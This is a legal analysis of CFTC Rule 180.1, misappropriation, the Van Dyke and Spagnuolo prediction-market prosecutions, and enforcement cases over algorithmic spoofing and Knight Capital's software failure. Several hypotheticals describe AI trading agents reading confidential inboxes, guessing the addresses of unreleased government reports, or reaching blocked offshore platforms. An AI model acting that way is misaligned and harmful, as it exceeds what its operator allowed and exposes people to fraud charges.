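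The oil industry's trade associations asked the CFTC to confirm that it would not combine different employees' knowledge to prove a company's state of mind. The CFTC refused because federal appeals courts disagree on the point and because the risk of being held liable this way gives companies a reason to maintain good internal communications and controls. The First Circuit allowed employees' knowledge to be combined in a 1987 case about currency reporting. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit found no support for doing so, and in 2004 the Fifth Circuit required that the individual who made the false statement have the necessary state of mind.

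Suppose a brokerage's network administrator knows that customers' orders sit in a shared folder, and a portfolio manager knows that the firm's agent searches every shared folder before it trades. Neither knows both facts. If a court adds their knowledge together, the firm knew that its agent could trade on customers' orders. Otherwise, the CFTC needs to show that one person knew enough to be reckless. In 2011 the CFTC knew of no case in which the government had relied on this collective-knowledge theory under section 10(b), so relying on it against an operator would be risky. The theory is also a good reason for one named person to review both what an agent can read and what it can trade.

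In the same rulemaking, the Petroleum Marketers Association of America wanted the CFTC to require logs and notices when a firm significantly changed the code of an automated trading algorithm, including how it interpreted news and social media. The CFTC declined because the proposal was beyond the scope of the rulemaking, but said it may consider a failure of supervision when deciding whether someone has violated Rule 180.1.

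### Government and exchange information

The Dodd-Frank Act also added what lawyers call the "Eddie Murphy rule". In the 1983 film *Trading Places*, Murphy's and Dan Aykroyd's characters intercept a stolen government report on the orange harvest and make a fortune in orange juice futures. Gary Gensler, then CFTC chairman, told Congress in 2010 that the trade would not have been illegal under the commodities statute.

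Section 4c(a)(3) bans federal employees and agents from using non-public information from their jobs for personal gain in futures, options or swaps, if the information may affect a price. The STOCK Act of 2012 extended the ban to members of Congress, judges and their staff. Section 4c(a)(4) bars all of these people from passing on the information for personal gain to help someone else trade, and bars the recipient from knowingly trading on it. It also bars anyone from trading on information they stole or misappropriated from the government, if they know, or recklessly disregard, that it may affect a price. A company that reports facts about its own operations to an agency may still trade on those facts.

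The theft provision can apply without an employment relationship or a confidentiality agreement, so an agent that gathers data aggressively could violate it. Suppose an agency plans to publish a crop report at noon. An agent infers the file's web address from those of earlier reports, finds that the file was uploaded at 11:40, and trades on it. The operator could argue that the file was on a public server, while the CFTC could argue that the agency had not released the report and that the operator's software bypassed the release time.

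The outcome would probably depend on whether a person told the agent to guess addresses, or knew that it did.

The CFTC first used these provisions against an event-contract trader in April 2026, when it charged Army sergeant Gannon Van Dyke (Katten, *Classified Intel, Crypto and a Special Forces Sergeant*).

Sections 9(d) and 9(e) of the Commodity Exchange Act separately prohibit employees of the CFTC, exchanges and self-regulatory organisations from misusing information from their work. David Miller, the CFTC's enforcement director, pointed to both sections in a March 2026 speech, summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *Prediction Markets*. An exchange employee who gives a personal trading agent access to a work inbox therefore risks a charge under these provisions as well as Rule 180.1. *Good News and Bad News* (2019), by the law firm Willkie, argues that only these employees can commit "insider"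 trading in futures, and that everyone else's offence is misappropriation. The CFTC has used the two terms more loosely.

### How the CFTC has used the rule

Arya Motazedi traded gasoline futures for his employer. Between September and November 2013 he arranged at least 34 trades between the company's account and two personal accounts, at prices that favoured the personal accounts. He also placed personal orders ahead of the company's on at least 12 occasions. The CFTC (2015) found that he had breached a duty of trust and confidence to his employer. He paid a $100,000 penalty and $216,955.80 in restitution, and the agency permanently banned him from trading. Cadwalader's *CFTC / CME Settle Misappropriation Case* reports that the New York Mercantile Exchange fined him another $100,000. It describes the settlement as the first use of the new power against trading in breach of a duty. Motazedi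 had also broken company policy, but the law firm McDermott thinks the CFTC would have found a violation even without that policy, because employment itself creates the duty.

Jon Ruggles, who ran fuel hedging at Delta Air Lines, traded the same products in accounts in his wife's name on 71 days in 2012. He usually opened a position in one of these accounts and placed an order to close it at a profitable price the market had not yet reached. He then sent an order from Delta's account large enough to fill his own. In a 2016 order, the CFTC found that he had misappropriated Delta's trading plans and made at least $3,501,306 in profit. He gave back $3.5 million, paid a $1.75 million penalty and accepted a permanent registration ban, according to Fox Business' *CFTC Orders Former Delta Executive Jon Ruggles To Pay $5.25 Million*. An operator creates the same opportunity if it lets one agent trade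 for clients and for itself, or lets two agents share a memory of pending orders.

Mathew Webb owned Classic Energy, a Houston firm that found counterparties for block trades in natural gas futures. In 2014 and 2015 he secretly took the other side of a customer's trade 63 times, for a total profit of $413,065. The CFTC based his duty on the firm's written agreements, his role as the customers' agent, and a CFTC rule for brokers (*In the Matter of Classic Energy LLC and Mathew D. Webb*). Willkie reports that Webb and the firm paid a $1.5 million penalty and Webb gave up his profits and accepted a trading ban until January 2022.

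The 2019 order against Webb also covers poor supervision. Classic let an outside trader, who worked only for Webb's trading company, sit within earshot of its brokers, with no safeguards to stop him hearing customers' orders. The CFTC treated this as a supervision failure without finding that he had traded on anything he overheard. An AI agent that can read a broker's chat channel may have similar access to customers' orders.

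Webb had meanwhile moved on to a larger scheme with Matthew Clark, a trader at an energy company. According to the CFTC's complaint, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Matthew Clark* (2022), the two men discussed it with a third trader, Peter Miller, at a wedding in August 2015. Clark would give Webb the company's orders for gas futures. An order for a single delivery month was the signal for Webb to show it only to Miller, who traded against the company at a favourable price and shared the profits. Surveillance software would struggle to spot this signal, because each message looked like an ordinary request to a broker. Clark's duty to the company came from his employment agreement and company policy.

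In a second order, the CFTC (2021) made Webb and Classic give up $585,000 and permanently banned both from trading. Webb also pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy charge. Miller and his firm later agreed to give up $135,788 and pay a $200,000 penalty, according to FastBull. On 2 February 2026, the CFTC announced a consent order that ended Clark's civil case (*Texas Resident To Pay Over $14 million For Misappropriation Of Confidential Information*, 2026). He must pay $6,532,360 in disgorgement and $7,709,509 in restitution, and he may never trade in these markets again. The restitution covers his employer's losses from a separate scheme, in which he took kickbacks for sending business to Classic. In the criminal case, a court had already sentenced him to six and a half years in prison.

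These defendants all settled, but Andrew Gizienski, a broker at EOX Holdings, went to trial. A client had given him discretion to trade the client's account, and he used it to trade against EOX's other customers without telling them. The exchange and two clearing firms had approved his control of the account. The CFTC sued in 2018 and publicly described the case as insider trading. In 2022 a jury rejected the Rule 180.1 claim but found 65 violations of Rule 155.4, which bans brokers from knowingly taking the other side of a customer's order without consent, and set a $6.5 million penalty.

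The Fifth Circuit reversed that penalty in *Commodity Futures v. EOX Holdings* (2024). Gizienski had no financial interest in the client's account, and in 39 years the CFTC had never publicly said that a broker in his position was "taking the other side". He and EOX therefore had no fair notice. The defendants did not challenge smaller penalties for disclosure of customers' orders, poor records and weak supervision.

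The jury gave no reasons for rejecting the insider-trading claim, and the Fifth Circuit did not consider it, so the decision does not narrow Rule 180.1. But operators could cite the decision if the CFTC extends an old rule to agents without warning. The settlements show how the agency reads Rule 180.1, but not whether a court would agree. None of the five defendants was a company using its own information for its own account.

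### A refinery's unannounced outage

A hypothetical refiner has five plants in one region. A fault shuts one for 20 days, and the company has not announced it. The plant makes 40,000 barrels of gasoline a day, so the company must buy 800,000 barrels elsewhere to supply its customers. The news will raise the price of gasoline. In this example, higher margins at the other four plants will more than make up for the lost output, so the company's shares will rise too.

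The refiner's trading agent reads the maintenance log and buys 800 gasoline futures, each for 42,000 gallons (1,000 barrels). If the price rises by 10 cents a gallon, the futures gain 800 × 42,000 × $0.10 = $3.36 million, which offsets the higher cost of the replacement fuel. Rule 180.1 allows this because the refiner lawfully holds the information, owes the sellers no duty to disclose it, and has not deceived anyone.

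If the agent buys 2,400 contracts instead, the extra 1,600 gain $6.72 million and hedge nothing. This is still not insider trading under Rule 180.1, because the CFTC did not distinguish between hedging and speculating on lawfully obtained information. Position limits apply, and so does the ban on manipulation if someone prolongs the outage to push the price up.

Suppose the same agent reads the same log and buys back the company's own shares. Some shareholders are selling to the company without knowing about the outage, so if the outage is material, the company must announce it or stop buying. The SEC has a strong case if a manager knows about the outage and lets the agent continue. If the people responsible for the buyback do not know, the company could try the SEC's defence for organisations, but this would probably fail because the agent could read the log.

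The outage might be material in one market and not the other. One plant can move regional gasoline prices but be too small to matter to the shareholders of a very large oil company. An operator therefore has to judge materiality separately for each instrument.

Finally, suppose the agent belongs to a contractor repairing the plant. The contractor has agreed to keep the refiner's information secret and use it only for the repair. Its agent finds the work order in a project inbox and buys 50 gasoline futures, which gain $210,000 on the same price rise. The refiner could lawfully have placed this order, but the contractor has misappropriated the refiner's information. Rule 180.1(b) does not protect the contractor, because it deceived the refiner, not the sellers of the futures. Buying the refiner's shares would also be misappropriation under Rule 10b-5.

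The details could change the result. If the agreement bans disclosure but does not mention use, the CFTC would have to argue that the two firms had an understanding about use, and a contractor cannot simply be treated like an employee such as Motazedi. If the refiner knows about the trading and agrees to it, the contractor has not deceived its source. If nobody at the contractor read the work order, the CFTC would have to show that connecting the agent to the inbox was reckless.

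### The two regimes compared

| | Securities: SEC, Rule 10b-5 | Futures and swaps: CFTC, Rule 180.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | To the company's shareholders (classical theory) or to the source of the information (misappropriation). Rule 14e-3 on tender offers requires no breach of duty. | A pre-existing duty from a law, rule, agreement, understanding or other source. Obtaining the information by fraud or deception can also violate the rule. |
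| **State of mind** | Intent or recklessness. Under the SEC's rule, awareness of the information makes a trade "on the basis of" it, though some courts require use. | Intent or recklessness. No awareness standard. The CFTC has kept open the option of adding employees' knowledge together. |
| **Disclosure** | Company insiders must disclose MNPI or abstain from trading. | No general duty to disclose, but statements to a counterparty must not mislead. |
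| **Own information** | A company generally may not trade its own shares on MNPI about itself. | A company may hedge or speculate on information about its own business. |
| **Government information** | General fraud rules apply, and the STOCK Act confirms that federal officials owe a duty. | Sections 4c(a)(3)–(4) ban misuse by officials, knowing use by people they tip, and trading on stolen information. |
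| **Defences** | Advance trading plans. For organisations, an unaware decision-maker and reasonable policies. | No equivalent of either defence in the rule. A trader can argue lawful possession, no duty, the source's consent or good faith. |

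## Event contracts: the Van Dyke and Google engineer prosecutions

Rule 180.1 applies to an event contract only if the contract is a swap or another transaction the rule covers. Coverage was not at issue in the gas and fuel cases because nobody disputes that the rule covers gasoline futures. Two federal prosecutions in Manhattan now depend largely on this question, and jury selection in the first began on 7 December 2026.

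### A soldier's bets on the capture of Maduro

Gannon Van Dyke is a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), he helped plan the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, and signed a nondisclosure agreement on 8 December 2025. On 24 December he applied for an account at a registered US exchange that listed contracts on Maduro's removal. He contacted customer support on 26, 27 and 28 December but never managed to open the account. On 26 December he also joined Polymarket, a prediction market. He used a virtual private network to reach its offshore platform, according to Meister, Griswold and colleagues in *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier*.

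The indictment alleges that Van Dyke spent about $33,934 on 13 "Yes" trades between 27 December and 2 January, according to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026). The contracts were on whether, by 31 January, US forces would be in Venezuela, Maduro would be out of power, the US would invade, or President Trump would invoke war powers.

From 29 December until 1:15 am on 3 January, a "Yes" contract on Maduro's removal by the end of January cost less than 13 cents, apart from one brief spike. US forces captured him before dawn on 3 January. The president announced it at 4:21 am, and within four minutes the price rose from 37.5 to 95.5 cents. Van Dyke allegedly made $409,881, about 12 times his stake, which is the same return as buying contracts at 7.6 cents and collecting $1 on each. A trading agent that read the president's post and bought immediately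 could have made up to 58 cents a contract from public information.

Prosecutors also rely on what he did afterwards. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* alleges that he sent most of the proceeds to a foreign cryptocurrency vault and that on 6 January he asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming that he had lost access to his email.

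In November 2025, Van Dyke saved a screenshot of an AI system's reply stating that the Special Forces have many classified files that the public cannot see. The CFTC cites the screenshot as evidence that he understood the information was not public. A trading agent's logs would hold much more evidence of this kind about its operator.

### The five counts

The Justice Department announced the indictment on 23 April 2026. It contains five charges:

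- **Use of confidential government information for personal gain.** Section 4c(a)(3) of the Commodity Exchange Act, part of the "Eddie Murphy rule", applies because Van Dyke is a federal employee. The maximum sentence is 10 years.
- **Theft of non-public government information.** This charge rests on section 4c(a)(4)(C), the theft provision of the same rule. The maximum is 10 years.
- **Commodities fraud.** This charge rests on section 6(c)(1) and Rule 180.1, and on breach of a duty to the Army. The maximum is 10 years.
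- **Wire fraud.** This is a general federal offence of fraud by electronic communication, with a maximum of 20 years.
- **An unlawful monetary transaction.** This charge concerns moving the proceeds of a crime, with a maximum of 10 years.

The first three charges could all fail if the Polymarket contracts were not swaps. The wire fraud charge does not depend on that, but it is open to a different challenge because it requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), the Second Circuit held that a health agency's confidential plans for payment rates were not property for this purpose. If prosecutors treat the military information as the property Van Dyke took, his lawyers can cite that decision. His nondisclosure agreement called the information government property, which helps the prosecution but does not settle the question. The fifth charge needs an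 underlying crime, so if the contracts were not swaps, it would depend on the wire fraud charge.

The CFTC filed a civil suit on the same day, seeking his profits, a financial penalty and a trading ban. In July his lawyers wrote to Judge Andrew Carter that "geopolitical bets are not 'swaps'", according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC’s First Event-Contract Insider Trading Lawsuit Challenged*. The civil suit is on hold while the criminal case goes ahead.

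### What the judge decided

Van Dyke made the same argument in a motion to dismiss the criminal charges. Judge Margaret Garnett denied the motion and left the swap question for trial, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026). ABC News also reports that the motion failed.

The ruling is a limited win for the government. A judge considering such a motion generally assumes the facts in the indictment are true and decides only whether they describe a crime. Garnett did not have to find that the Maduro contracts were swaps, and the jury may still decide that they were bets.

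The jury will apply the judge's definition. Noah Solowiejczyk, a former federal prosecutor quoted by McKool Smith, expects the details of that definition to matter most when the two sides argue over the jury instructions. An acquittal would settle little, because the jury would give no reasons and prosecutors could not appeal. A conviction would probably go to the Second Circuit on appeal, and that court's interpretation would bind every federal trial court in New York.

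Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer, Mark Geragos, also argues that Van Dyke kept to his nondisclosure agreements because he never disclosed the operation. Garnett has ruled that the defence cannot present this argument to the jury as an answer to insider trading, although she may reconsider if Van Dyke testifies. The CFTC also relies on military ethics rules that ban using non-public information for private gain.

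Geragos has also said that "all of this information was out there". If the jury believes that public reports prompted the trades, the Rule 180.1 charge could fail, since that rule has no awareness standard. The argument is hard to win because Van Dyke opened the account less than three weeks after joining the operation and bet only on "Yes".

The defence also plans to argue that such trading by soldiers was not widely seen as improper. Prosecutors want the judge to exclude this argument unless Van Dyke shows that he knew of other soldiers' bets when he placed his own.

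### The Google engineer

US authorities arrested Michele Spagnuolo, an information security engineer at Google, in May 2026 over Polymarket trades that allegedly made more than $1.2 million. Trading under the name "AlphaRaccoon", he bet, among other things, that the singer D4vd would be Google's most-searched person of 2025. He is charged with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and the CFTC has brought a parallel action. Both cases are based on his alleged misappropriation of Google's internal search data, according to Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading*.

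Spagnuolo moved to dismiss the criminal charges on 2 September. His three arguments appear in a Wired article quoted at length in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

The first argument is that the contracts are not swaps. Spagnuolo's lawyers say that if a bet on a search ranking is a swap, then so is a charity raffle or a bet on a local ping-pong match. This argument is stronger for Spagnuolo than for Van Dyke. In Van Dyke's case, the CFTC can point to the effect of Maduro's removal on crude oil, Venezuelan bonds and the Venezuelan currency. Who ranks as the most-searched person might affect a singer's sales or the price of some advertising, but that link is much weaker.

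Spagnuolo also argues that US law does not apply to him. He is not a US citizen, he lived in Zurich when he allegedly traded, and a Panamanian company formally runs the offshore platform. The Commodity Exchange Act's swap provisions generally apply to activity abroad only if it has a direct and significant connection with US commerce. The government has evidence of such a connection. The CFTC says in its complaint against Van Dyke that most of the Polymarket team that chose contracts and wrote their rules worked in New York at the time. The Second Circuit also took a broad view of the Act's foreign reach in September 2025, in a case about a swap bought by a non-US entity. A petition filed in April 2026 asked the Supreme Court to review that decision.

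His third argument is that the search data had no commercial value to Google. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the planned contents of a newspaper column were the newspaper's property, and that a reporter committed wire fraud by helping others trade on them. Google's unpublished annual ranking looks quite similar, because Google also planned to publish it and had an interest in deciding when.

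The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December. Spagnuolo is not accused of misusing government information, so commodities fraud is his only charge under the Commodity Exchange Act. If he wins on the swap question, the wire fraud charge could still go to trial.

Trading an event contract can break Rule 180.1 even if the trader hasn't misappropriated information. Akin Gump describes a CFTC action against George Santos, a former congressman, over a contract connected with the State of the Union address. The agency found that he made misleading public statements about his travel plans to move the price in favour of whichever position he held. The fraud lay in those statements, since the information about his plans was his own. An agent that can trade and post from its operator's social media account could create the same problem.

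### When an event contract is a swap

Besides swaps, Rule 180.1 covers futures and commodity sales. The futures category requires a registered exchange, so it does not fit Polymarket's offshore platform. The commodity category also fits poorly, because a bet on a ranking or a president's removal is not a sale of goods in any ordinary sense. Both prosecutions therefore depend on the contracts qualifying as swaps.

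The Commodity Exchange Act defines a swap in several alternative clauses. The one relevant to event contracts covers a contract under which a payment depends on whether, or to what extent, an "event or contingency" occurs. The event must be "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

Almost every dispute is about those last words. A broad reading covers any event that could have some economic effect, while a narrow reading covers only events that are themselves economic. A contract on whether the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates qualifies under both readings. A contract on a football game qualifies under the broad reading, because the result affects ticket sales and advertising, but probably not under the narrow one.

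In October 2025, a federal judge in Nevada held that contracts on who wins a game were not swaps, because the statute refers to whether an event occurs and a win is the outcome of an event. That distinction would not help Van Dyke much, since Maduro's removal is an event that either occurs or does not, but it could help Spagnuolo, because first place in a ranking looks more like an outcome.

### The split among the appeals courts

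The main appeals concern sports contracts. Kalshi, which is a registered exchange, and other platforms want federal courts to stop states from enforcing gambling laws against them. They argue that sports contracts are swaps, that the CFTC alone regulates swaps, and that federal law therefore displaces state law.

The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania, accepted the broad reading in April 2026. It found that sports contracts could be swaps because sporting results can have economic consequences. Judge Maloney, a trial judge in Michigan, later criticised that decision for setting no limit on when an event is "associated with" economic effects, according to Blockport's *Judge rejects Polymarket, Robinhood injunctions*. He thought such a broad test could turn contracts on many ordinary events into federally regulated derivatives.

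Michigan is in the Sixth Circuit, where trial judges had already disagreed. A Tennessee judge sided with Kalshi in February, while an Ohio judge concluded that its contracts probably fall outside the definition of a swap. The Sixth Circuit panel that heard both disputes appeared sceptical that sports contracts are swaps, according to Morvillo Abramowitz's *A Swap By Any Other Name, Part II* (2026).

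By 2 October, prosecutors in the Van Dyke case were arguing that the Maduro contracts "are inherently economic" and therefore swaps even under the Sixth Circuit's test, according to *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026). The wording suggests that the test considers the nature of the event, not just its possible effects. Prosecutors said the contracts qualify regardless of what two appeals courts have held. These are the Sixth Circuit and presumably the Ninth, which ruled in August.

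The Supreme Court has not yet interpreted the definition, but Todd Phillips, a financial regulation expert quoted in the Wired article, thinks the issue will probably reach it. The platforms keep losing in some trial courts. In New York, a judge in the federal district where Van Dyke is being tried refused to block the state from regulating Kalshi's sports contracts, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets*. On 4 December, a Utah judge refused the federal government's request to temporarily stop the state from enforcing its gambling law (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ's 'absurd' gamble to rescue billion-dollar firm craps out* (2026)).

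These decisions matter to the two prosecutions because the same definition applies. If a football result is "associated with" an economic consequence, then the fall of an oil-producing country's president certainly is. But a court could exclude football results and still include Maduro's fall, as the prosecutors argue. Spagnuolo would benefit more than Van Dyke from the Sixth Circuit's reading, and is at greater risk from the Third Circuit's.

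The sports decisions are an imperfect guide to the criminal cases, and none of the three appeals courts binds a judge in Manhattan. Courts in the sports cases must also decide whether Congress meant to displace state gambling law, so a judge could accept that a contract is a swap and still let the state regulate it. A judge may also read "swap" narrowly out of reluctance to take a traditional power from the states, a concern that hardly arises when the federal government prosecutes a soldier for misusing federal secrets. Criminal defendants, however, can ask the court to resolve real ambiguity in their favour and can argue that they had no fair notice, as the broker Gizienski successfully did in the Fifth Circuit.

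If Kalshi proves that its sports contracts are swaps, it will also expose some of its customers to Rule 180.1, such as a team doctor who trades on a confidential injury report. If the states win, the doctor may escape Rule 180.1 but could still face wire fraud charges and liability under state gambling law.

### Contracts on a single company

Some event contracts may be security-based swaps. These include swaps that depend on an event relating to a single issuer of securities, if the event directly affects the issuer's financial statements, financial condition or financial obligations. Securities law treats security-based swaps as securities, so Rule 10b-5 and the awareness standard apply. Retail customers may generally trade them only on a national securities exchange, so a prediction market that offers them to the public may itself be breaking the law.

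A binary option, which pays a fixed amount or nothing, is easier to classify if it depends on a share price. For example, a contract that pays $1 if a company's shares close above $50 on Friday is probably an option on a security, which would put it under the SEC's rules even if a website presents it as a yes-or-no question.

Contracts on reported figures are less clear. A contract that pays out if a company reports quarterly earnings above $1.50 a share depends on an event at a single issuer and concerns its financial statements, so the SEC has a strong claim to jurisdiction over it. A platform might argue that announcing the earnings does not *affect* the financial statements, because the company has already earned the money. That argument seems weak, since the contract is effectively a bet on what those statements contain. A contract on how many cars a company delivered is harder to classify,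 because deliveries affect revenue but do not appear in the accounts. A contract on whether the chief executive will say a particular word on the earnings call probably falls outside the SEC's definition, though it must still pass the economic-consequence test to be a swap at all.

The classification can decide whether a company may trade. In the earlier example, a refiner has an unannounced outage that will raise its profits, and its agent buys "Yes" on the company reporting earnings of more than $1.50 a share. If the contract is an ordinary swap, Rule 180.1 lets the refiner trade on its own lawfully held information. If it is a security-based swap, the SEC could treat the same purchase much like a buyback of the refiner's own shares, and the agent has probably traded on MNPI.

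The border matters less for an outsider who breaches a duty, because both regulators prohibit misappropriation. An employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faces charges over Polymarket bets on audit clients (Tupikova, 2026). An auditor who used clients' confidential results to place such bets would have a poor defence under either regulator's rules. The border would still affect how easily a firm could argue that its agent held the results but did not use them.

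### What an operator should assume for now

An operator should treat every event contract as a swap when deciding whether its agent may trade on non-public information. If the contracts turn out not to be swaps, the operator has forgone a few trades. If it instead argues that they are gambling and loses, it may face the same charges as Van Dyke. Even if it won on the swap question, it could still face a wire fraud charge, which carries the longest maximum sentence in his indictment.

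When an operator wants to use a freedom that only the CFTC's rules provide, it is safer to assume that the SEC's rules apply. A company should not let its agent trade contracts about the company's own results, deals or share price on the theory that futures traders may trade on what they know. Until the SEC and CFTC settle their definitions, the company should apply the SEC's rules to any contract about a single listed company, and restrict trading in that contract whenever it restricts trading in the listed company's shares.

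Operators should be equally cautious about offshore trading. Both agencies charged Van Dyke even though he used a foreign platform, and Spagnuolo's challenge to the reach of US law appears unresolved. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet and a general instruction to find the best price could easily reach such a platform without anyone at the firm intending it. The operator should decide in advance which platforms the agent may use, and should not rely on the agent to treat a blocked connection as a reason to stop.

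## Enforcement against algorithmic trading: Coscia, Knight Capital and Two Sigma

US authorities were punishing people and firms for what trading programs did long before language models could trade. In some cases, they proved a person's intent to break the law from what that person had designed the program to do. In others, they penalised a firm for weak controls without having to prove that anyone intended harm. None of the main cases is about insider trading, but they are the best guide available to how a court or regulator would treat an operator whose agent trades unlawfully.

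### Michael Coscia's decoy orders

Spoofing means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade against it. A spoofer places large orders to create a false impression of supply or demand, trades at the price this produces, and then cancels them. Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in 2010.

Michael Coscia used software to spoof futures markets for about ten weeks from August 2011. The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes one round in copper futures. Coscia offered to sell five contracts at $3.2755 a pound, slightly above the market price. He then placed large buy orders at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750, which made demand seem to be rising, and his five contracts sold. Next he bid for five contracts at $3.2750 and placed sell orders for 184 contracts at slightly higher prices, which made supply seem plentiful. He bought his five contracts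 back, and the program immediately cancelled the large orders.

The whole round took about two-thirds of a second. A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so Coscia made 5 × 25,000 × $0.0005 = $62.50. His software repeated the pattern tens of thousands of times in copper and other markets, placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned him $1.4 million.

Coscia had commissioned two programs for this, Flash Trader and Quote Trader. Their designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The software cancelled the large orders if a set time passed (usually milliseconds), if another trader filled part of a large order, or if the small order filled completely. The small orders had no similar safeguards. When the CFTC asked Coscia why, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

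The trading records matched the design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. On the Intercontinental Exchange, the figures were about 52% and 0.5%. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

### How the Seventh Circuit found intent

Coscia argued on appeal that the ban was too vague to enforce fairly. He said that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing tangible distinguished his cancellations from theirs. The court answered that the ban depends on what the trader intends when placing the order. A fill-or-kill order, which is canceled unless it is filled at once, is lawful because the trader hopes it will fill, whereas Coscia had designed his large orders to avoid being filled.

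Coscia also argued that his large orders were real. Anybody could have traded against them, and some traders did. The court accepted that the orders were executable but found them deceptive because they gave a false impression of supply and demand.

Direct proof of a person's state of mind is rare, so the court allowed the jury to infer it from circumstantial evidence. Besides Park's testimony and the fill rates, the court relied on how briefly Coscia's large orders lasted. Only 0.57% of them stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. Coscia's average order was also about 16 times the size of his average trade, while other traders' ratios ran from 0.91 to 2.64. The court said that no single piece of evidence necessarily established spoofing, but that together the evidence was easily enough.

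The rule about partial fills was probably the most damaging part of the design. Traders who want to sell 50 contracts and have sold three do not usually cancel the other 47 within milliseconds. This can be innocent, because a sudden fill may mean that the other side knows something, and Coscia said at trial that cancelling reduced his risk. But Park's testimony about what Coscia had asked for made that explanation hard to believe, because it connected the behavior shown in the statistics to what Coscia wanted.

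### Jitesh Thakkar, who wrote the code

Prosecutors then tried to convict a programmer who had not placed the orders himself. Jitesh Thakkar ran Edge Financial Technologies, a small software firm in Illinois. His customer was Navinder Sarao, a London trader known for his part in the 2010 "flash crash". In 2018 a grand jury indicted Thakkar on one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*.

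Edge had built Sarao a function called "Back-of-Book". According to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020), the function kept Sarao's orders behind all others at the same price, which made them the least likely to trade, and cancelled an order as soon as it was partly filled. Coscia's program also cancelled orders as soon as they were partly filled.

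Sarao paid Edge $24,200 and used the software to make more than $1 million from spoofed trades, according to Perkins Coie's *Novel Spoofing Case Against Software Developer Ends in Mistrial* (2019). The central issue at trial was whether Thakkar knew what the function was for. Prosecutors pointed out that he called himself an expert in trading technology and had worked closely with Sarao to refine the software. Thakkar said that a programmer should not be criminally responsible for a customer's trades.

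The judge acquitted him of conspiracy during the trial because there was no evidence that he and Sarao had agreed to anything unlawful. Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports that the jury split ten to two in his favour on the other counts and that the government dropped the case in April 2019. The firm adds that prosecutors had also lost the only other spoofing trial since Coscia's.

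The CFTC did better in its civil suit. In September 2020 Edge accepted a court order finding that it had written the function knowing that Sarao planned to spoof. It gave up its $24,200 fee, paid a $48,400 penalty and accepted a two-year ban on programming for CFTC-regulated markets. But the proposed settlement also permanently dismissed the claims against Thakkar personally, as Jim Hamilton's blog (2020) noted. Because Edge settled, no court tested the finding about what the firm knew.

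The two prosecutions suggest that a program's design is good evidence against the person who ordered and used it, but much weaker evidence against the programmer unless other evidence shows what the programmer knew. A company that supplies a general-purpose language model is even further removed from the trade than Thakkar was, because it does not build a cancellation rule for a particular customer and usually cannot see which market the customer will trade in.

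Engineers can face enforcement if there is good evidence of what they knew. On 1 April 2026 the CFTC announced a final settlement with Nishad Singh, former head of engineering at the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Baker Botts' *CFTC Settlement in Singh Matter Highlights Cooperation Credit and Aiding-and-Abetting Claims* highlights the use of fraud and aiding-and-abetting claims against an executive who did not trade. Singh had pleaded guilty in the parallel criminal case and co-operated, and the agency did not fine him.

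### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight Capital was a large broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) begins its account in 2003.

Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. Its Power Peg function counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the share counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if activated.

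In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers use a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July a technician copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages but missed one, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

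On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The first arrived at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated the old Power Peg code, which began sending child orders without counting the shares it had already traded. Knight's technicians tried to fix the problem while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

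In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced millions of child orders and more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Knight had limits that might have stopped this. The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the router. Its main risk monitor displayed positions after the trades, did not show the limits, sent no automatic alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but the monitor could not stop new orders.

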